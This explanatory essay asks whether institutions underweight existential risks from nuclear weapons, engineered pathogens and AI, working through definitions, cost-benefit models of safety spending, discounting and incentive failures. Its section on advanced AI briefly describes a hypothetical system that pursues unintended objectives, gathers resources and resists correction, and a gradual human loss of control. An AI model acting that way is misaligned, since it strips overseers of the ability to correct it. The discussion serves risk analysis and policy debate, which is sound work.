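# Do institutions underweight existential risks from technology, and should they slow the technology or govern it?

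## Existential risk from technology: the basic ideas

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. People who study these risks worry less about asteroids and volcanoes than about technologies that exist or may soon exist: nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and, most of all in recent years, artificial intelligence (AI). They disagree about whether governments and companies take these dangers seriously enough, and about whether society should slow the development of a dangerous technology or let it continue under rules on how people build and use it.

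### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in a 2002 paper. He defined a risk as existential if the bad outcome would annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In 2013 he narrowed the first condition to *premature* extinction and specified that the second concerned potential for "desirable future development". Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, call these the field's canonical definitions. Greaves explains the need for the word "premature" in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Humanity will die out at some point whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will eventually run out of usable energy. If people lasted as long as physics allows, their end would not be a catastrophe in any sense relevant to decisions.

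Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, gave a shorter version in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk as a risk of such an event. The catastrophe could be extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover, or a permanent dystopia. His definition mentions only humanity, but Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* quotes him explaining that he does not mean that only humans count.

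Humanity can suffer an existential catastrophe without going extinct. A pathogen that killed everyone would cause both, but a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would be an existential catastrophe even though billions of people went on living. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a milder-looking variant in which humanity survives AI, perhaps in material comfort, but permanently loses any real influence over where civilisation goes.

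A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills a large share of humanity without necessarily ending it. If a nuclear war killed two billion people and the survivors rebuilt over the next three centuries, it would be the worst disaster in history. It would not be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would recover its long-term prospects.

Writers differ on how many deaths make a catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets the threshold at harm on the scale of several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global social and political order, and treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk. Several million people are less than 0.1% of those now alive. A reader can therefore infer almost nothing about the chance of extinction from a 20% estimate of an AI catastrophe in this sense, so any such estimate should be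 reported with its threshold.

Cremer and Kemp criticize the second half of Bostrom's definition, which depends on what humanity has the potential for. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom lists failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature, as a kind of existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp point out that this puts a billion years of sustainable and fair life without major technological progress in the same class as extinction in a nuclear war next year. They think few people would accept this classification, and they trace it to a cluster of minority views: that the best world is the one with the largest total of well-being, that there is great value in moving beyond present human nature, and that effects on the far future should often decide what people do now.

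This is a good objection, and it bears directly on whether to slow technology. If permanent stagnation is an existential catastrophe by definition, then permanently halting a technology is suspect before anyone has looked at the evidence. But the objection doesn't affect the first half of the definition. People can think that everyone's death or an endless dictatorship would be very bad without relying on utilitarian arithmetic or a view about space settlement. They can also describe a permanent, drastic loss of prospects without specifying what a good future would contain.

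*Endgame Philosophy* contains a different complaint, that Bostrom's scheme puts genocide, and mass suffering that humanity survives, into the lesser class of catastrophes. That description is accurate, but the scheme sorts disasters by scope and permanence, and it becomes objectionable mainly when someone reads it as a ranking of what deserves concern.

### Why technology

In the Future of Life Institute's interview *The Precipice*, Ord points out that *Homo sapiens* has lived with asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural plagues for about 200,000 years. If such hazards often wiped out species like ours, humans would very probably not have survived this long. Our survival therefore puts a low upper limit on the natural extinction risk in any one century.

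We have no comparable record for human-made dangers. Nuclear weapons have existed only since 1945, and eight decades without a nuclear extinction are good evidence against a very high annual risk but weak evidence against a moderate one. Biologists have been able to alter the genes of microbes for about fifty years, and AI systems that can work for hours on their own are newer. There is no track record for a machine more capable than its makers in every field.

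That argument removes a reassurance but does not show that the risk is high, since most new things turn out to be harmless to the species. Ord goes further. EA Forum's *Anthropogenic existential risk* quotes his estimate that human-made existential risk over the next century is about a thousand times the natural risk. The survival record supports only his estimate of the natural risk, and his estimate of the human-made risk rests on his judgement of each technology. His general reason for expecting the gap, given in the introduction to *The Precipice*, is that humanity has become powerful enough to destroy itself, while its wisdom has grown "only falteringly, if at all".

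### Three routes to catastrophe

**Nuclear weapons.** After a large nuclear war, burning cities could throw soot high into the atmosphere, where it would block sunlight for years and ruin harvests far from any explosion. Scientists call this nuclear winter. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), citing 1983 work by the astronomer Carl Sagan, uses the prolonged collapse of agriculture that might follow as its example of an existential catastrophe.

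**Engineered pathogens.** Someone could alter a microbe so that it spreads more easily or kills more often than its natural relatives, then release it by accident or on purpose. The resulting pandemic might spread too fast for vaccines to stop it, and might cut off supplies of food, power and medical care. In *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, a review of Ord's book, Maheshwari concedes that a pandemic might not destroy humanity by itself, and sees the danger in its combination with other failures.

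**Advanced AI.** Developers might build a system that plans and acts better than people do but pursues objectives they didn't intend it to have. Because money, computers and freedom of action help with almost any objective, the system might gather them and resist correction. People might also lose control more slowly, by handing over one decision after another until they can no longer take them back. As Sienicki and Sienicki stress, neither scenario requires a machine that hates anyone.

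The AI route is the least familiar, and part of the reason to take it seriously is how companies make these systems. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes AI as "grown more than designed". Engineers use an enormous amount of computation to repeat a simple adjustment step, which produces a complex system whose inner workings nobody wrote down. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that AI can become a source of existential risk without matching humans in every area. The gradual route in particular seems to require much less capability than that. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) treats these accumulative risks separately from decisive ones.

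The argument for each of these routes is weakest near the end. People live on every continent and on remote islands, in very different conditions, and a disaster would have to kill all of them or leave the survivors permanently unable to rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that separate evidence is needed that the first failure would happen, that it would spread, that attempts to stop it would fail, and that recovery would fail. Proof that AI can cause severe disruption does not show that recovery would fail. *The Loss of Control Playbook* concedes that there may not be many ways to reach an extinction-level outcome. Permanent disempowerment avoids part of this difficulty because nobody has to die, but anyone who predicts it needs to explain why people could never reverse it.

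A technology can also add to existential risk without being able to end humanity directly. Ord uses the term "existential risk factor" for a condition that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe or weakens the response to one. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) applies the idea to AI far less capable than superintelligence, which would far surpass the best human minds in nearly every field. An AI tool would be a risk factor if it helped a novice make a pathogen or left a general less time to decide whether a missile warning was false.

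### Whose errors?

The word "institutions" covers very different kinds of bodies, and there is no reason to expect them all to make the same mistakes.

Legislatures can bind everyone in a country, but they act slowly. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, complains that legislation "moves very slowly" while AI advances very fast, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In his own essay, he worries that governments' early measures are at least a year behind the technology.

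Regulators have expertise and a mandate, and they learn a great deal from accidents. Aviation became safe largely in that way. But nobody would be left to investigate an existential catastrophe. Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020) warns that as the stakes rise, people will not always get the chance to learn from their mistakes. Regulators may also be too strict about the risks inside their mandate while ignoring larger ones outside it, if the public blames them for every harm they permitted and never for a benefit they blocked.

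International bodies that deal with cross-border risks have little power to compel their members. International oversight is even weaker for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. According to Business Standard, recent AI laws in California and New York require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents but create no global authority to oversee such models.

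Companies know most about what they are building and can change course faster than any parliament. But a firm that waits bears the losses from the delay, while everyone shares the safety. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* describes laboratories trying to balance safety work against investors' demands for new models.

A competent regulator can correct a reckless company, and a legislature can give a weak regulator new powers. The problem is serious when all three underweight the risk, for different reasons, because nobody is left to correct the mistake.

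### Three questions

Arguments about existential risk often run together three questions that are better kept apart.

1. *Do institutions give the risk too little weight?* To underweight a risk is to spend less on reducing it, or to restrain a technology less, than some stated standard calls for. One such standard is cost-benefit analysis, which compares the cost of a measure with the value of the harm it prevents.
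2. *How probable is the catastrophe?*
3. *What should be done?* Slowing changes how fast a technology advances. Governing it without slowing changes the conditions under which people build and use it, through tests, licences, liability or inspection.

An institution can underweight the risk of a catastrophe that will almost certainly never happen. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-ten-thousand chance of killing everyone this century amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. A government that could cheaply reduce that risk but spent nothing on it would be underweighting it by almost any standard.

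Someone can also think institutions neglect the risk and still oppose slowing down. If only the careful developers slow down, the careless ones take the lead. Common Dreams reports that Americans who oppose a slowdown often make this argument about China. A technology may also lower other dangers, and *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* allows that safe and powerful AI could reduce existential risk overall. Finally, measures against existential risk may themselves do humanity more harm than good. Cremer and Kemp call this danger "response risk" and say that history offers many precedents.

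Anthropic's strategy has long been to take the danger of AI seriously and build frontier models anyway, on the theory that a responsible company at the frontier could lead its rivals to adopt better practices. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, shares the worry about AI but rejects the strategy, because a company that races to set an example also gives everyone else a reason to race.

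Conversely, someone could favour slowing AI down without believing it poses any extinction risk. They might share the view of the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted in Common Dreams, who denies that superintelligence is coming and fears the people who control the software.

The three answers partly depend on one another. A probability of zero would end the discussion, and a risk that nobody could reduce, or learn how to reduce, would merit no spending, however large it was. The probability also depends on what people do. In the essay that Mowshowitz discusses, Amodei describes the size of the risks as "something we could change with our actions". If he is right, "the probability of an AI catastrophe" always means the probability given some course of policy, and two experts with very different numbers may agree about the technology but disagree about what governments will do.

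### The dispute in late 2026

By late 2026, some leaders of the companies developing advanced AI were calling for restraint. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei argued only law could secure widespread compliance. The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed limits on how far machine intelligence may exceed human intelligence. Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, separately warned that people could lose control of systems that improve themselves. The underlying concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Some critics want far more than this. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to pause advanced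 AI development and ban superintelligence. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, noted that Wang had neither promised a slowdown at Meta nor asked for government intervention. Business Standard points out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has set out a clear, generally accepted definition of when a system becomes too capable to deploy.

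## How much weight such a risk should get

Governments use cost-benefit analysis to decide how much to spend on road safety and cleaner air. Applying the same analysis to the death of a whole population produces startling sums, and much of the debate is about whether to believe them.

### Counting only people now alive

The calculation starts from the value of a statistical life, the amount a government assigns to reducing risk by enough to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets it at $14.2 million in the version in force since March 2026. Figures like this come from what people pay, or say they would pay, to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent, on average, one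 death.

There are about 340 million Americans. Valued at $14.2 million each, their lives are worth about $4.8 quadrillion. A measure that cut the chance of everyone dying by 0.1 percentage points would prevent 340,000 expected American deaths and be worth about $4.8 trillion.

Shulman and Thornley, in a chapter for the volume *Essays on Longtermism*, give a more careful version. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They base its probability mainly on Ord's judgements about the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the combined risk is 17% per century, or about 1.85% per decade. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

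The inputs don't quite match, because Ord's first two figures are for existential catastrophes and a full-scale nuclear war would not necessarily kill five billion people. But the conclusion depends much less on the total risk than on how much of that risk spending could remove.

Shulman and Thornley propose a decade of US spending on prototype vaccines, protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and AI safety research. They expect the programme to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the risk of catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, or one in a thousand. That would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the official range when they wrote, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. They assume that all the costs come at the start and all the benefits at the end, and they discount the benefits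 by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. About $510 billion of that goes to Americans already alive, so the benefits exceed the cost even if only those people are counted. With less cautious assumptions (a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are more than twenty times the costs.

Actual spending was far below this. Shulman and Thornley put US biosecurity spending at about $3 billion in 2019, and spending on catastrophic risks from AI at less than $100 million a year.

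The weakest part of the argument is the 0.1-point figure, which nobody has measured. Ord, replying to the chapter, also points out that a package can pass a cost-benefit test on average while many of its parts fail, and that cost-benefit analysts look at each part. He adds that Britain has about a fifth of America's population and uses a much lower value of life, so the same package would do about 25 times worse there. Shulman and Thornley answer that their main calculation was deliberately conservative, and that smaller countries could share the costs. Both replies seem reasonable, though the second makes the case depend on international agreement. The argument still supports the claim that the best parts of the package pass easily and that governments were not buying nearly enough of them, but this is narrower than the claim that they should spend $400 billion.

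### What people could actually pay

$4.8 quadrillion is about 155 times the annual output of the United States. Nobody could pay that, and a group of people can't be willing to pay more than they will ever have. The problem comes from applying a price for small risks to large ones. At the official figure, removing 0.1 percentage points of risk is worth $14,200 per person, which is a large sum but a conceivable one. Removing ten percentage points would be worth $1.42 million per person, more than most people could raise by selling everything they own.

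The Stanford economist Charles Jones meets the objection by putting income into the calculation. In the model of Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction. The more she spends on safety, the less she has to live on, and the more each remaining dollar matters to her. She should stop when the next dollar would do her as much good in consumption as in safety. At that point

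s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

where *s* is the share of income spent on safety, *δ* is the probability of extinction, and *η* is the percentage by which that probability falls when spending rises by 1%. *V* is the value of her remaining life, measured in years of consumption. With $10 million for a life and $56,000 for a year's consumption, *V* is about 180. Jones first tries deliberately low values, a 1% risk and an *η* of 0.01. The answer is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

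His full model describes how spending lowers the risk:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here *δ₀* is the risk with no spending, *φ* is the largest fraction of it that spending could remove, and *α* sets how quickly spending *x* removes that fraction. In the baseline case, the risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which reduces the risk to 0.67%. Halving the initial risk lowers the optimal spending to 8.3% of GDP. Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in reduced activity during Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he does not claim that this was the right amount.

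Nobody knows the true values of the inputs, so Jones ran ten million simulations, drawing the initial risk from between 0% and 2% and varying the other inputs widely. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs, which Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, translates into more than $310 billion a year. It was zero in 33% of the runs.

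With the other baseline values unchanged, Jones finds that a risk of 0.1% justifies no spending at all. But his curve doesn't allow for unusually effective early spending. If a year's GDP removes half of the removable risk, the first billion dollars removes only about 0.002% of it. A well-chosen research programme or a stockpile of masks might do far better, and then some spending would make sense at much lower risks. His finding therefore applies mainly to large, inefficient programmes.

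Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, finds Jones's main conclusion "incontrovertible" but observes that Jones does not say who would do the spending. According to Gans's *i think we will be ok*, she also noted that society's spending on protection from asteroids implies a value of life nearer $750,000 than $10 million. At that value, Shulman and Thornley's conservative calculation fails, with benefits of roughly $140 billion before any discounting. But actual spending on catastrophes is a poor standard here, because if whatever a government spends reveals the right value of life, no government can ever underweight a risk.

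### When the dangerous technology is also valuable

The only cost of safety considered so far is money. Stopping a technology would also mean losing whatever good it could do. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk that good could justify.

In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by a rate *g* for each year of use and carries a probability *δ* of killing everyone. It is worth continuing as long as

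δ × v(c) ≤ g

where *v(c)* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For Americans that is about $250,000 over $40,000, or roughly 6. As people grow richer, *v(c)* rises: they have more to lose and less use for another dollar. At some point they should stop.

How soon people should stop using the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Suppose that AI brings 10% annual growth and a 1% annual risk of extinction. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare (logarithmic utility), people should run the AI for 40 years. Over that time they would face a one-in-three chance of extinction, and they would end up 55 times richer if they survived. Suppose instead that welfare approaches a ceiling, as it does when the parameter *γ*, which measures how sharply extra consumption loses value, equals 2. Then they should stop after four and a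 half years, with a cumulative risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, they should not start in either case.

Jones understandably finds the logarithmic results unappealing. In a second model, where the whole risk comes at once, logarithmic utility would justify accepting any chance of extinction short of certainty in return for infinite consumption. With *γ* = 2, welfare has a ceiling, so even infinite consumption adds only modestly to it. The highest acceptable one-time risk is then 4.9% for 10% growth and only 7.1% for infinite consumption.

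Longer life is different, because people would be risking their lives to gain more years of life. If AI also halved the ordinary death rate, so that people lived 200 years on average instead of 100, the acceptable risk for 10% growth would rise from 4.9% to 29%. But this compares using the AI with never using it. Jones notes that waiting may be better if the risk can be lowered in the meantime. A halved death rate does not justify a 29% risk if the same medicine could arrive later at a 2% risk.

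### Counting people who don't exist yet

Everything above treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population. The two are the same for a selfish individual, who has a 10% chance of dying either way. But many people think extinction is worse, because it also prevents everything that would have come afterwards.

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. Bostrom's 2013 paper gives the best-known calculation behind it. If Earth supports a billion people at a time for another billion years, about 10¹⁶ more lives are possible, over a million times the number of people now alive. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation.

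Shulman and Thornley think this argument goes too far. A government that accepted it would have to impose extreme sacrifices on living people for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would remove it from office. Shulman and Thornley would rather the government count what people are willing to pay out of their own concern for the future. If each American would give $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges from which survivors might rebuild. Ord replies that someone can value future people as much as living people and still believe in limits on what a state may demand of its citizens. That seems right ethically, but a finance ministry also needs to know how much risk a billion dollars must remove, and it can't work that out just from knowing that a great deal is at stake.

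The philosopher David Thorstad has attacked the arithmetic in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) and *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024). Humanity can only realize the value of a billion-year future if it survives that long. For even a one-in-100-million chance of that, the average extinction risk per century would have to be no higher than about two in a million. People who believe that the risk this century is one in six cannot simply assume that later centuries will be that safe.

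His basic model makes the point neatly. Let every century of human life have the value *v*, and let the risk of extinction be *r* in every century. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) / r

With a risk of one in six per century, the expected value of the future is 5*v*, or five centuries' worth. If we could eliminate all the risk in this century, we would gain this century for certain and then face the same future as before, for a total of 6*v*. The gain is *v* for any *r*, so a higher estimate of the danger does not raise the value of removing this century's risk.

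Longtermists reply that the present may be an unusually dangerous period. If people get through it and the risk then falls to one in 10,000 per century, a one-percentage-point cut in this century's risk is worth about 100 centuries of human life, compared with 0.06 of a century in the constant-risk model. Thorstad accepts the mathematics but doubts that the risk will fall this way. For the argument to work, the fall has to be steep, soon and very long-lasting, and he finds the usual reasons for expecting it weak. Settling other planets, for instance, would not obviously protect anyone from a hostile AI. He adds that the calculations usually assume a population near the limit of what the environment can support, whereas birth rates are falling in much of the world.

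Thorstad's objections remove the astronomical numbers but not the whole case for counting the future. If ten billion people live in every century and the risk of extinction stays at one in six per century, extinction this century would prevent about six trillion years of human life. The eight billion people now alive have perhaps 320 billion years left between them. On these rough figures, counting the future multiplies the stakes by about twenty, far less than a million but still too much to leave out. When Jones adds just one future generation, as large as the present one, his baseline answer rises from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%.

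More concern for the future can favour either caution or risk-taking. In Jones's model, if AI offers infinite consumption but no gain in lifespan, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the discount rate does. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because every later generation would enjoy the longer lives. I read this mainly as a warning about adding up benefits over an endless future without discounting them.

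### Discounting

Governments give a benefit less weight the later it comes, because people are impatient, future people will probably be richer and need an extra dollar less, and there may be nobody alive to enjoy it.

Discounting makes a modest difference over a decade. A rate of 7% a year roughly halved the benefits Shulman and Thornley estimated. Over a century, it matters more than every other factor. If the $4.8 trillion from the earlier example comes in 100 years, it is worth about $250 billion today at a 3% rate and less than $6 billion at 7%.

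James, in *How to address sustainability risk in a dangerous universe*, argues that no single discount rate gives sensible answers. At a market rate of about 6%, the far future hardly counts, and governments will spend too little on preventing extinction. The Stern Review, a British government study of climate change, used 1.4%, and James objects that such a low rate would make governments set policy for people who may live centuries from now. He proposes that a society first decide what kind of world it owes its descendants, then use market rates to find the cheapest way to provide it. This makes the ethical choice explicit, but it doesn't settle the disputed question of how much risk of failure the descendants should have to accept.

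The choice of discount rate matters less for AI risk than it seems to. People who think an AI catastrophe could happen within ten or twenty years expect that it would kill people who are already alive, and no commonly used discount rate makes those deaths negligible.

### When the expected loss has no limit

All these calculations assume that the expected loss is finite. In a 2009 paper on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman showed that it can be infinite, a result known as the dismal theorem.

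Weitzman's argument concerns the tail of a probability distribution, the part that describes extreme outcomes. A tail is fat if worse outcomes don't become unlikely much faster than they become worse. Suppose that each tenfold fall in humanity's consumption is ten times less likely than the one before, but makes an extra dollar a hundred times more valuable to the survivors. Each step down then adds ten times as much as the last to the expected value of that dollar. The sum grows without limit, so people today should apparently give up almost everything to guarantee their successors a little more. Weitzman argued that we should expect fat tails when we estimate the spread of outcomes from few observations, because we can't rule out that the spread is much larger than it has looked.

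William Nordhaus, also an economist, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions, including a very fat tail and a value of extra consumption that grows without limit as people approach destitution. Robert Pindyck rejected the second condition, arguing that a dollar cannot be infinitely valuable to anyone. If its value has a maximum, the expected loss is finite, and a thin-tailed distribution can justify more spending than a fat-tailed one.

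I find the replies to the infinite result convincing. Extinction is one of the easier cases, because if a life has a finite value, so does the loss of eight billion lives. The theorem is still a warning about method, because the answer may depend mostly on where the analyst cuts off the tail of the distribution, and observation gives little guidance on where to cut it.

### A one-in-a-million risk and a one-in-ten risk

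Suppose that a technology has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone within the next decade, and another has a one-in-ten chance. The standards give these results:

| Standard | One in a million | One in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Official value of life, Americans only | Removing the risk is worth $4.8 billion | $480 trillion, over 15 years of US output |
| Jones's spending model, baseline values | Spend nothing | Spend about 40% of GDP a year |
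| Jones's test for using AI, *γ* = 2, 10% growth | Use it | Don't use it, unless it greatly lengthens life |
| 10¹⁶ future lives | 10 billion expected lives | A million billion expected lives |
| Constant one-in-six risk per century | Stakes about 20 times those of the living | The same multiple |
| Dismal theorem, with no limit on losses | No finite answer | No finite answer |

The 40% figure comes from putting a 10% risk into Jones's equation and changing nothing else. It shouldn't be treated as a budget, because no one knows how to spend $12 trillion a year on safety. The dismal theorem can't distinguish between these two risks, so it doesn't help decide how much weight either should get.

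Cheap protection against a one-in-a-million risk is worthwhile by nearly every standard. Surveys of dangerous asteroids cost about $100 million and may have removed a risk of about this size, which is a bargain if removing it is worth $4.8 billion. Jones's figure of zero doesn't contradict this, because his curve leaves out such cheap measures. But giving up a valuable technology to avoid a risk this small would be justified only if we count 10¹⁶ lives, which assumes the long, safe future that Thorstad doubts.

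For the large risk, every standard that gives an answer supports spending far more than the $100 million a year that Shulman and Thornley found was being spent on AI risk, provided that the spending would actually reduce the risk. This is true even if we ignore future generations and value each life at Chevalier's $750,000. At that value, a one-in-ten risk amounts to an expected loss of about $25 trillion, counting only American lives.

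The case for forgoing the technology is much less secure. At a one-in-ten risk, it holds if the benefit of extra wealth falls off quickly and AI does little for health. It fails if utility is logarithmic, or if AI would double the human lifespan and no safer method could do the same.

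## Why governments and companies may give these risks too little weight

By most of the standards in the last section, governments spend too little on preventing catastrophes. Economists, lawyers and psychologists have proposed several explanations, which differ on who is to blame and which risks people are likely to neglect. Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, focuses on psychology and law in *The tragedy of the uncommons* (2016). Andrew Leigh, an economist and assistant minister in the Australian government, focuses on incentives in *The economics of human extinction*, his Giblin Lecture of May 2026, published by the Australian Treasury.

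### A benefit that everyone shares

The survival of humanity is a public good, meaning that people benefit from it whether or not they have paid for it. If Australia makes its laboratories safer, every other country becomes a little safer too, but Australian taxpayers pay the whole cost. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and is worth $50 billion to the world, shared equally among everyone alive. About one person in 300 is Australian, so Australia's share is roughly $170 million, and a government that counts only its own citizens will reject the measure. Each government also has reason to hope that another will pay.

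Leigh extends the argument to people who don't exist yet. They make up most of those who would gain from humanity's survival, but they cannot vote, sue or pay anyone to protect them. Their interests affect policy only as far as living people choose to care about them.

If free-riding is the main problem, we should expect small countries to do very little about global risks and large ones to do noticeably more, because a large country keeps more of the benefit. There is some evidence for this, since the United States has paid for most of the search for dangerous asteroids, which protects everyone. But American spending on other risks is harder to explain this way. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, an American government with no interest in foreigners or future generations would still have bought the best parts of their package. Free-riding may explain why a small country does little, but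 the American failure to buy these measures must have another cause.

### Gains for the developer, losses for everyone

In Leigh's model, the probability of extinction rises with *A*, the stock of dangerous capability, and falls with *D*, the capacity to defend against it. Companies have strong reasons to add to *A*, because a more capable AI model earns money. They have weaker reasons to add to *D*, because a better safety technique also helps their rivals and people who will never be their customers. Leigh concludes that markets produce too much capability and too little protection.

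Legal scholar Gabriel Weil applies the point to AI companies in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). The host summarizes the worry that a company will be more relaxed than it should be about the risk of destroying the world, because that would be much worse for the world than for the company.

A company's expected loss from a dangerous release can be far smaller than society's. In a hypothetical case, a company worth $100 billion could release a model that would earn $1 billion in profit but have a 0.1% chance of killing everyone. The company's own expected loss is 0.1% of its value, or $100 million, so the release looks profitable. At the official US value of a statistical life, the expected loss to Americans alone is $4.8 trillion.

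The executives would die too, but counting their deaths adds little to the expected loss. If a thousand people control the company and each values his or her life at $14.2 million, the addition is only about $14 million. For a company with ten million small shareholders, the same calculation adds $142 billion, so the release would be very bad for them. But small shareholders seldom hear about such decisions, let alone make them.

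If this explanation is right, we would expect companies to fund safety work that also pleases customers, such as making a model follow instructions reliably, and neglect work that mostly benefits others. Leigh bases this argument on incentives and gives no figures on how companies divide their research budgets. Anthropic's decision to postpone a training run counts against the explanation, because the company accepted a private loss for a shared benefit. But Amodei thinks only law could secure widespread compliance, which suggests that he doesn't expect many rivals to do the same, and competition gives them a further reason not to.

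### Damages that nobody could collect

When one party profits from an activity that endangers others, the standard legal remedy is to make it pay for any harm it causes. The prospect of paying makes people careful. This remedy fails for a global disaster because a company can lose no more than it owns, and limited liability protects its shareholders from losing more than they invested. A company worth $100 billion therefore has the same financial reason to avoid a $100 billion disaster as a $100 trillion one. Insurance does not solve this problem, because no insurer could pay the larger claim either.

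The Institute for Law & AI adds that a bad enough disaster might leave no working courts to hear the case. Wiener calls the general problem underdeterrence. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI probably comes from scenarios where no court could enforce an award. He would have courts impose extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. But in an online discussion of the idea, Weil concedes that this deters only those large disasters that have smaller, more likely versions. If the first serious accident is the catastrophe itself, courts will have had no earlier case in which to impose the extra damages.

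We would therefore expect companies to be most careful about frequent harms whose damages they can afford to pay, and least careful about a disaster that arrives without warning. This reasoning is hard to fault, but it is almost entirely deduction, since no company has faced a claim for a global catastrophe. It also doesn't explain the risk from nuclear weapons, the oldest of the dangerous technologies, because governments own them and fear of lawsuits has never much affected how they handle them.

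### Short terms of office

When a government acts to prevent a disaster, voters see the cost and inconvenience, but they can't easily tell whether the disaster would have happened without that action. Leigh thinks this leads politicians to focus on visible emergencies. Recchia and Belfield, two risk researchers at Cambridge, point out that many extreme risks could take decades to materialise, far longer than politicians usually plan for.

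Shulman and Thornley estimate a 1.85% risk of catastrophe per decade, which is about 0.7% per four-year term. A government that ignores the risk completely therefore has a better than 99% chance of finishing its term without a catastrophe, so a minister who cares only about re-election would spend money on other things.

The best direct evidence comes from interviews with people who work on these policies. *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) draws on interviews with 16 people concerned with policy on AI or biotechnology, including civil servants from the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission. Many of them thought existing arrangements were inadequate. Early in 2020, a UN official responsible for health security said that if a crisis came the next day, it would already be too late. Several thought governments would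 build better systems only after a sizeable disaster. The sample is not representative, because Nathan and Hyams found their interviewees through contacts and referrals, and officials often think their own field deserves more attention. Their accounts are still useful because they worked in the system whose failings they described.

Elections can't be the whole explanation, because elected governments do plan for some remote dangers. Recchia and Belfield note that defence ministries often have procedures for making decisions about extreme risks. Countries order submarines that will enter service long after the ministers who approved them have retired. Defence has permanent institutions, identifiable enemies and contractors who lobby for it, while protection against engineered pandemics has much less of all three. Short terms probably do the most harm where no permanent body is responsible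 for countering their effects. If elections were the main cause, we would also expect unelected governments to take better care of the distant future, but neither Leigh nor Recchia and Belfield offer evidence that they do.

### No experience to learn from

In a tragedy of the commons, people ruin something they share, such as a fishery, because each gains by taking more. Societies sometimes avoid this because they can see the catch shrinking and agree on limits. Wiener coined the phrase "tragedy of the uncommons" for rare catastrophes that people misjudge and mismanage. Nobody can learn from repeated extinctions, and he considers this a better argument for acting in advance than uncertainty. The distinction is useful because people are uncertain about almost everything, but they can try again after most mistakes.

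One reason is the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. No one remembers a human extinction, so people may treat it as less likely than it is. Official statistics also depend on past events. Insurers can price the risk of a house fire, which Leigh puts at about one in 300 a year, because they have long records of fires, but a finance ministry has no such records for engineered pandemics.

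Availability can also lead people to give a risk too much weight. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2009) explains that people may take excessive precautions when relevant events come readily to mind and too few when they don't. Yudkowsky (2008) cites a 1978 experiment in which participants severely overestimated how often people die from rare causes. Most people have never seen an AI catastrophe, but films may make one come readily to mind.

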